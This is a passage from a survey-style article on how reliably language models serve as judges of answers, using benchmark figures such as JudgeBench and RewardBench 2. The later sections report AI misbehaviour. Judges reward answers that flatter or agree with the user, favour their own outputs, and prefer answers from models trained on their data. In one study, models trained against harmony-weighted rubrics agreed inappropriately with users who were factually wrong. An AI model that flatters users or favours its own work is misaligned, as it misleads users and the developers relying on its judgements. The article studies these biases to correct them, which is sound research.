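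A strong judge can do better with a detailed marking scheme. *PLawBench* (2026) compared three judges with legal experts on practical legal work. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had correlations with the experts' scores of roughly 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the task and the type of correlation. The two small open judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had correlations with people's scores of only 0.28 and 0.34, and agreed more with each other than with people. They also scored answers higher than people did, by 23 and 10 points on average. The weak correlations matter more for preference data, because they mean that the judges often rank answers differently from people. A constant excess would cancel out when a judge compares two answers.

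### When the judge can see the right answer

Agreement is much higher when the judge only has to compare an answer with a known solution. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 36 models to multiple-choice, reading-comprehension and mathematics questions. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-v1.5 marked each answer correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in its prompt. Eleven people independently labelled a random sample, and their 3,212 annotations agreed with the model's labels 97.5% of the time. This task is much narrower than choosing the better of two essays, because often the judge only has to recognise that two differently written answers mean the same thing.

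Even this task is too hard for some judges. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared smaller models' labels with Nemotron's. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 matched 99.1% of Nemotron's labels on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, but 80.9% on CoQA, where answers to questions about a passage can take many forms. The 0.6-billion-parameter version matched only 50.2% on ARC-Challenge. A judge's accuracy also depends on how many of the answers it grades are right. BLEURT, an older text-similarity measure, was 85% accurate on answers to a hard mathematics contest and 15% accurate on answers to an easy science test, as one would expect from a grader that marked nearly every answer wrong.

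*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested why the reference helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers three times for correctness. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a person's answer as the reference. The researchers also recorded whether each judge had itself answered the question correctly. The table gives the kappas between judges and human annotators on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

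| Judge | Reference | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions the judge had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | None | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Human-written | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Human-written | 0.78 | 0.63 |

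A judge without a reference has to work out the solution itself, and a mistake it would also make looks right to it. Using its own answer as the reference probably makes this worse, because the judge then compares both candidates with its own error. A correct reference removes most of the problem. The small Qwen model with a correct reference did as well as or better than GPT-4o without one.

The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference. It rose to 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were right, and to 0.69 with human-written references. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had altered to contain an error. Unchecked references carry this risk. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning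 questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

A reference answer helps a judge less when many different answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on questions with one correct answer. Its balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, was 0.65 with no supporting material, 0.85 with background text and 0.92 with the reference answer. On news summaries, where one good summary can include facts that another leaves out, giving the judge a human-written summary worked no better than giving it no evidence, and it led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors.

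*RAVEL* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its judge scored pieces of writing, and a high-quality reference improved its agreement with people more than any other part of the set-up. Without the reference, the judge matched human preferences on only 56% of pairs in the end-to-end writing task. Both results can hold if a reference can serve as an example of good work when ranking texts, but not as a complete list of the true statements a text may contain.

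Judges also don't always use the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to grade by the replacements when these contradicted what the model had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges graded answers correctly despite being given deliberately wrong references. The same behavior could produce wrong grades when the reference is right and the judge is wrong.

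### JudgeBench: one correct answer and one subtle error

Human preferences are a poor reference for hard problems, since a hurried annotator may choose the more plausible answer over the correct one. Tan and colleagues therefore built JudgeBench from questions with known solutions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, and paired one of each. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o-mini helped remove answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their format. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

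A judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and scores a point only if it favours the correct answer overall. One correct verdict and one tie are enough, but contradictory verdicts count as an error. Tan and colleagues say random guessing would score 50%, but a judge that picked one of the two answers at random, separately for each order, would score only 25%. A score below 50%, such as Claude 3 Haiku's 33%, can therefore come from inconsistency or from a preference for wrong answers.

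GPT-4o scored 56.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high effort, scored 80.9%. Liu and colleagues report 59.8% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for o3-mini from the same results because they average the four subject scores. Their method gives the 42 programming pairs, all of which o3-mini judged correctly, as much weight as the 154 knowledge pairs, where it scored 67.5%.

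Tan and colleagues also asked models to solve the problems directly. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, both within two percentage points of their scores as judges. This fits the findings in *No Free Labels*, although random guessing would score differently on the two tasks. The solving and judging scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%) and worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%).

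Judges may be less accurate when they compare two of their own answers. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while other judges' scores fell by only one to seven points. If one model writes both answers and then labels them, its labels may therefore be less accurate than its general score as a judge suggests.

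### RewardBench 2 and current scores

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score a judge can get by guessing. In five of its six subject areas, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

The researchers verified the label of every mathematics and safety example by hand, and used programs to test whether answers followed precise instructions. For the 475 factual questions, they accepted a label when two language models independently agreed on it, and checked a sample themselves. The reference labels for a quarter of the benchmark therefore come partly from model judges.

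A judge scores lower when picking the best of four answers than when picking the better of two, because it has to prefer the good answer to three bad ones instead of one. If those three comparisons were independent, a judge with 93% accuracy on each would have a best-of-four score of about 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best-of-four score in 2025 was 79.5%.

| Judge | Year published | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
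|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | 80.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | – | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | – | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | 2026 | – | 68.3 (without Ties) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with evaluation guide | 2026 | – | 86.8 (without Ties) |
| Open Rubric System | 2026 | 91.6 | 90.7 |

*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports the highest scores. Its model reads both answers in each pair and then writes criteria for judging them, following general principles that the developers refined in advance. When the model wrote the criteria from the question alone, the RewardBench 2 score fell to 86.2. The full system scored 82.3 on a set of human preferences from PPE, clearly lower than on either benchmark in the table.

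*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 18.5 points as a judge without retraining. For each subject, a model used 100 labelled examples to write a reusable guide to judging. These guides raised the judge's safety score from 68.0 to 96.4 and its score on precise instructions from 45.0 to 76.1. Such large gains suggest that the judge made many of its earlier errors because it lacked information about the standard. When the model wrote criteria for each question without labelled examples, the judge's average rose by only 0.4 points, and the same approach lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 57.0 to 50.6. A few hundred trustworthy labels can therefore improve a judge substantially, but the examples came from the same benchmark as the test, and a real pipeline's prompts may differ more from the examples.

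Longer instructions can make a judge less accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro made one error on about 250 true-or-false verdicts with the basic prompt, and GPT-5.5 made none. With a long prompt, DeepSeek made 44. Other recent results on harder work are weaker. *AgentJudgeBench* tests whether judges can assess systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Without the correct solution, every judge it covers scored 77–82% on the hard tasks, regardless of model size.

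### How an average hides errors on close pairs

A single accuracy figure averages over pairs that almost any judge could rank and pairs that are hard to tell apart. For example, if 60% of the pairs in a dataset are easy and 40% are close, a judge that is right on 85% of the easy pairs and 60% of the close ones has an overall accuracy of 75%.

| Type of pair | Number | Accuracy | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
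|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60,000 | 85% | 51,000 | 9,000 |
| Close | 40,000 | 60% | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 75% | 75,000 | 25,000 |

The judge's average accuracy of 75% is higher than its accuracy on close pairs and lower than its accuracy on the rest. Close pairs make up 40% of the data but contain 64% of the wrong labels. If the same judge labelled a dataset with 80% close pairs, its overall accuracy would drop to 65%.

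Benchmark scores also depend on difficulty. Under identical scoring, GPT-4o matched 79.5% of the labels on MT-Bench and 56.6% on JudgeBench. The Fellowship judge was tested on answers from different systems, and it may have been less accurate on successive drafts from one model. Measuring accuracy separately for wide and narrow gaps in quality would reveal such a drop, and would require human labels on only a sample of each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a statistical method that estimates how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer and lets those rates differ between parts of a dataset. It reports that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on fixes such as repeated votes.

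### Why repetition cannot measure accuracy

A short calculation shows why a self-consistent judge can still be wrong. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right answer on a particular pair. The probability that two independent runs give the same verdict is

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

This value is the same for q and 1 − q, so it can't distinguish a pair that the judge gets right 95% of the time from one that it gets wrong 95% of the time. In both cases, the judge gives the same verdict twice about 90% of the time.

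Two judges with 75% accuracy can have very different self-consistency. A judge that is always right on three quarters of the pairs and always wrong on the rest repeats its verdict 100% of the time. A judge with a 75% chance of being right on every pair gives the same verdict twice only 62.5% of the time.

Repeated votes help only when a judge's errors vary from run to run, and real judges often seem to repeat the same errors. Liu and colleagues report that taking the majority of 32 votes instead of a single vote raised the accuracy of J1-Llama-70B, a model trained to judge, from 66.3% to 67.0% on human preferences and from 72.9% to 73.7% on questions with correct answers. The smaller J1-Llama-8B gained 2.7 points on the questions with correct answers but only 0.3 on human preferences. Krumdick and colleagues used the majority of five runs for every verdict, and GPT-4o's kappa was still only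 0.30 on questions it had answered wrongly.

### Judges and people on the same items

A judge's errors are easier to interpret if we know how often people disagree about the same answers. In *No Free Labels*, annotators had the correct solution and strict instructions, yet all three clearly agreed on only 54% of the answers. The paper excluded the 14% for which there was no consensus or the consensus was "not sure", so the judges' kappas cover only answers on which people reached a verdict. Unless someone adds a similar filter, a pipeline will label the ambiguous answers too.

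In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors rated GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, using the official answers as a reference, and reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other. A model grader agreed with the human verdict on 88.3% of answers, but the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.74. The grader was therefore less reliable than a second person, even though its raw agreement looks high. Nearly all of its errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted, often because the answers were correct but not specific enough. These errors made up 10.8% of all answers, while the grader accepted only 0.9% that people had rejected.

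On looser tasks, a model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as it did with each of the two people in the summarization test described earlier. This can happen when the judge is more accurate than either person. In the example at the start of this section, two people who are each right 80% of the time would agree with each other on 68% of pairs, while the judge, which is right 90% of the time, would agree with each of them on 74%. It can also happen when the judge has learned the average taste of many people and each annotator departs from it in a different way. Agreement figures alone can't show which explanation is right, and summaries usually have no answer key to check against.

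## What judges systematically favour

Some of a judge's mistakes are random, while others consistently favour one kind of answer, such as the longer one. Suppose two judges each label 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer is better in exactly half of them. The first judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, regardless of length. Its mistakes cancel out, so it chooses the longer answer 500 times. The second judge is always right when the longer answer is better, but wrong on 40% of the pairs in which the shorter one is better. It is also 80% accurate, but it chooses the longer answer 700 times. A model trained on the second judge's labels can learn to favour longer answers.

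To find such a bias, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge may change its verdict by chance. If a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when the prompt is repeated and 26 when the answers swap places, the excess is 16. The study tested two older judges and five from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The answer pairs came from public preference datasets or from GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote a clear and a less clear answer to each question. The study used the existing labels without a new human check.

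| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

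Each number is how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond what would be expected by chance. The newest judges in this test show almost no position bias, but they still react to tone and citations as strongly as earlier judges did.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started instead from human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, removing a feature such as flattery from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. Their taxonomy of 12 biases excludes plain errors of knowledge, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. The table gives the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

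| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Agreement with user | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 11.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| Selene-1-Mini (trained to judge) | 23.9% | 47.9% | 21.6% | 30.0% | 15.1% |
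| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 13.7% | – |

These rates include verdicts that changed by chance. Over all 12 tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which shows a clear bias. The researchers discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label. This removed pairs in which rewriting had changed which response was better, but also pairs that Gemini misjudged, so the benchmark may understate biases that Gemini shares.

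### Position

An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders should pick position A half the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far judges strayed from 50% on MT-Bench, and found gaps ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. They had switched off reasoning in several newer models, including GPT-5.4, which may have made those judges look more biased than they are in normal use.

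The order of the answers matters more when they are hard to tell apart. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

A judge with little position bias on one task can have a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found 908 comparisons with inconsistent verdicts. The model picked whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers that contain advertising and reports that swapping the order led to inconsistent verdicts 31% of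 the time on average, and 24% for the most consistent judge. These figures include random changes as well as position bias, but the task is relevant because it depends on taste, as much preference data does.

Cheaper judges can also bring back position bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical 2026 judge costs 37 times as much. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 8 and 24 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, depending on the model. For the two models built on Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 8 and 14, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B as an ordinary judge.

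Every prompt in that experiment told the judge to ignore the order, so the instruction alone is not enough. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. A pipeline can then average the two results to cancel the preference for a position. Averaging changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. A pipeline can instead drop pairs with contradictory verdicts, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4, but this probably removes close pairs more often than easy ones, and so changes what a model learns from the dataset.

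### Length

Judges in 2023 and 2024 generally preferred longer answers, but this is no longer true. When Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 judges on answers padded with redundant sentences, the judges hardly ever shifted towards the padded answer. They shifted away from it, which changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts when the better answer was padded. This is partly reasonable, because filler makes an answer worse to read. But a benchmark that pads only the worse answer would record such a judge as unbiased.

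*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used pairs of answers of equal quality, one of which had an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added nothing. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT families tended to reward the clause, although they penalised obvious filler. Preferences about length also vary by model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges leaned towards expanded answers, Claude leaned slightly towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five correctly preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off.

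Published figures on length bias differ widely, partly because studies measure it in different ways. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, the highest being 0.01. This suggests that judges have no strong general preference for longer answers, but an average over ordinary pairs can hide opposite reactions to filler and to apparent detail. Zhou, Huang and colleagues rewrote answers to change their length and found much more bias, including a rate of 30.5% for o4-mini, a capable reasoning model. However, they shortened the better answer as well as lengthening the worse one, and shortening may remove content that a judge is right to value.

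Length bias can be corrected in the evaluation or in the training data. AlpacaEval 2 uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For training data, developers cap the difference in length between the two answers in a pair, as the Allen Institute did for part of Olmo 3. Both methods risk removing real differences in quality, because a fuller answer is sometimes better. Telling the judge to avoid length bias does little. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, added such an instruction to the prompts of four open judges, and at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

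### Formatting and tone

Attractive formatting misled even the strongest judges in the table of injected rewrites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 22.1%, its worst result among the 12 biases, and reward models had rates between 20% and 50%. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rich formatting and fake references also swayed human judges.

The two experiments seem to conflict on emotional tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found it to be one of the weaker biases, with a rate of 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Lukassen and colleagues found it to be the strongest. The likely reason is that they added the tone to different answers. Recent judges penalise angry or gushing answers. If the tone is in the worse answer, the penalty leads to the correct verdict and the judge looks robust. When Lukassen and colleagues put the tone in the better answer, the 2026 judges chose that answer 55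 to 77 percentage points less often.

It is harder to say how much of this is bias. Both answers in those pairs were correct and differed mainly in clarity. GPT-4-Turbo's emotional rewrites may have made the better answer less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were right. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which fits this explanation. Only human ratings of the rewritten answers could settle the question, and the experiment did not include any.

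There is no equivalent of order swapping for style bias. One option is to have a model rewrite both answers in a neutral style before judging, though this may alter their content. Another is to retrain the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the rejected answer had the misleading feature, and report less bias with little loss of general accuracy.

### Citations

The classic test of whether judges favour citations adds an invented one to the worse answer and counts how often the judge switches to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured such answers, but the 2026 judges penalise invented citations. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding one to the better answer made these judges choose it 32 to 39 percentage points less often. They may have been right to do so, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how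 judges treat real citations.

Hou and colleagues studied how real citations affect judges' choices. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which researchers had chosen between two answers to a scientific question, and 169 similar human-labelled comparisons from a second dataset. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B then judged the same pairs in both orders. A regression separated the effect of citations from those of length and content. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning on SciArena changed when its advantage over the other answer rose by one standard deviation.

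| Feature | Human researchers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | Llama −2.1, Skywork −12.8, no clear effect for the other two |
| Greater length | No clear effect | Strong preference in Gemma and Qwen |

Both people and model judges prefer answers that cite varied sources, but the preference is about three to four times as strong in the judges. The human annotators could open the cited papers. The judges had only the text, so they could react to how the citations looked but not to whether the citations supported the claims. These are associations in existing answers, so some unmeasured quality that goes with varied citations could explain part of the effect. Getting reliable labels on cited answers would require checking the sources in a separate step.

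### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so the number of agreeable answers is a poor measure of flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement where the context calls for correction or doubt. To find out whether models learn it from people's preferences, the researchers examined three datasets with human labels. A model grader scored how far each answer validated the user. On a test set of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

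Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one with how often it was less validating. The first share exceeded the second by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. They conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets.

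However, some groups of people do share this bias, and who labels the data makes a large difference. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points, higher than for their valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the margin for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points.

A judge's instructions can add further bias. The same researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading rules that emphasised it and another that suppressed it, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used model-generated labels to train a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against each set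 of rules.

After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress it and 37.9% for those trained under neutral rules. The difference between emphasising and suppressing is modest, but emphasising led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the difference varied. The practical remedy is to check the grading rules for phrases that reward agreement and to balance the data between claims that deserve agreement and claims that don't.

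Direct tests also suggest that judges favour answers that agree with or flatter the user. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues changed the worse answer to do either, the stronger general-purpose judges got 8% to 15% of their previously correct verdicts wrong, and reward models got 10% to 21% wrong.

### Differences of taste

Many pairs contain a detailed answer and a brief one, neither of them wrong. A judge that consistently picks the detailed one is not mistaken, but its labels still favour detail. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such preferences in the verdicts of 21 language models on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. Each model chose a winner and separately judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

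Judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, yet all of them found the second plan more specific. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights with a regression and found them stable within a judge but quite different between judges. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

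Seven human raters, judging 21 selected cases, agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that people also disagree more about which attributes matter than about the attributes themselves.

The high averages somewhat overstate how often the judges agree. The 85.9% figure covers only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, and it excludes two judges with severe position bias. When judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so in a good share of these cases they also disagreed about the facts.

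Because the weights explain much of a judge's preferences, changing them can adjust its judgments without retraining the model. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each source's reference labels, some from humans, some from models and some from benchmark rules. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per source, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they compared. Reweighting makes a judge follow the reference labels more closely, including any bias in them.

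### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. One proposed mechanism is self-recognition. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can recognise their own text and choose it more often. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes another possible mechanism, in which judges favour text they find easy to predict (text with low perplexity). This usually includes a model's own writing and other writing that resembles it.

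A judge may often choose its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. If a model writes the better answer 80% of the time, a perfect judge would choose that model's answer 80% of the time. Studies therefore need a separate measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements of the same answers and treats the difference as bias.

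Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this approach too. Judges vote for their own inferior answers mostly on hard questions, where they may be guessing. To account for this, the researchers kept the judge, the question and the opposing answer the same, but replaced the judge's own answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On AlpacaEval, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39% and other models' inferior answers 32%, a bias of seven percentage points.

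They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the old methods measured remained, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, however, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by 19, though each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions.

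The control is imperfect for open-ended tasks because other models decided which answers were inferior, and two answers that both lose to a third may still differ in quality. It also measures only a judge's preference for its own answers over those of other models, so if some of the replacement answers came from the judge's own family, a preference for that family's style would cancel out.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy and worthwhile precaution, but it doesn't help if the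 judge responds to a familiar style. The only remedy for that is to use an unrelated judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned a familiar style from another model's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as a judge overrating a student model because the judge is related to the generator, the model that produced the student's training data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

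In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of two small models to imitate each set of answers. The generators then served as judges and compared the students with one another. For two generators i and j, the leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

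where W_ij is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i. The score is the average percentage by which a student's win rate from its own generator exceeds the mean of the two judges' figures. Since both judges see the same answers, a real difference in quality would not by itself raise the score.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good and the judges equally biased, this score would mean that each judge gave its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other student 38%. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last result may mean that neither judge is biased or that both favour similar responses, because the score detects only differences between the two judges.

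| Relation between generator and judge, or training method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only labels pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to a pipeline in which a model labels answers that others wrote. The figure could be higher in pipelines where one model both writes and labels, because a student that imitates the model's answers picks up its style directly, whereas labels pass on only its preferences.

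The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. Their guesses were close to chance, although a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a follow-up test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. These results fit the idea that judges favour familiar text whether or not they can identify its source.

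When a developer trains a student model on model-made data and a related judge prefers the student's style, the higher win rate can be mistaken for proof that the data is good. Something like this may have happened with Olmo 3, where new data labelled by GPT-4.1 raised the score on the GPT-judged AlpacaEval 2 but not the average over all benchmarks. The answers may also have become more pleasant to read, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the published scores.

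The obvious remedy is to use an unrelated judge, as Banerjee and colleagues did when they labelled with Qwen and evaluated with gpt-oss. But developers often don't disclose whose outputs a model learned from, so it can be hard to tell which judges are unrelated. Li and colleagues also tried to correct a related judge, using human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student's answer than the other answer. Warning the judge in the prompt and paraphrasing the answers did not help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

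## Panels and debates of several judges

A single judge passes its biases on to every label it gives. Some pipelines instead have several different models vote, in the hope that their separate biases cancel out. The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. If judges err independently and each labels 70% of pairs correctly, a majority of three is right on 78% of pairs, a majority of nine on 90% and a majority of 25 on 98%.

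The effect reverses when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right about a misleading pair, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. Both calculations assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely.

### Early evidence for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. Each model marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer in its prompt. The panel decided by majority vote. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

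| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

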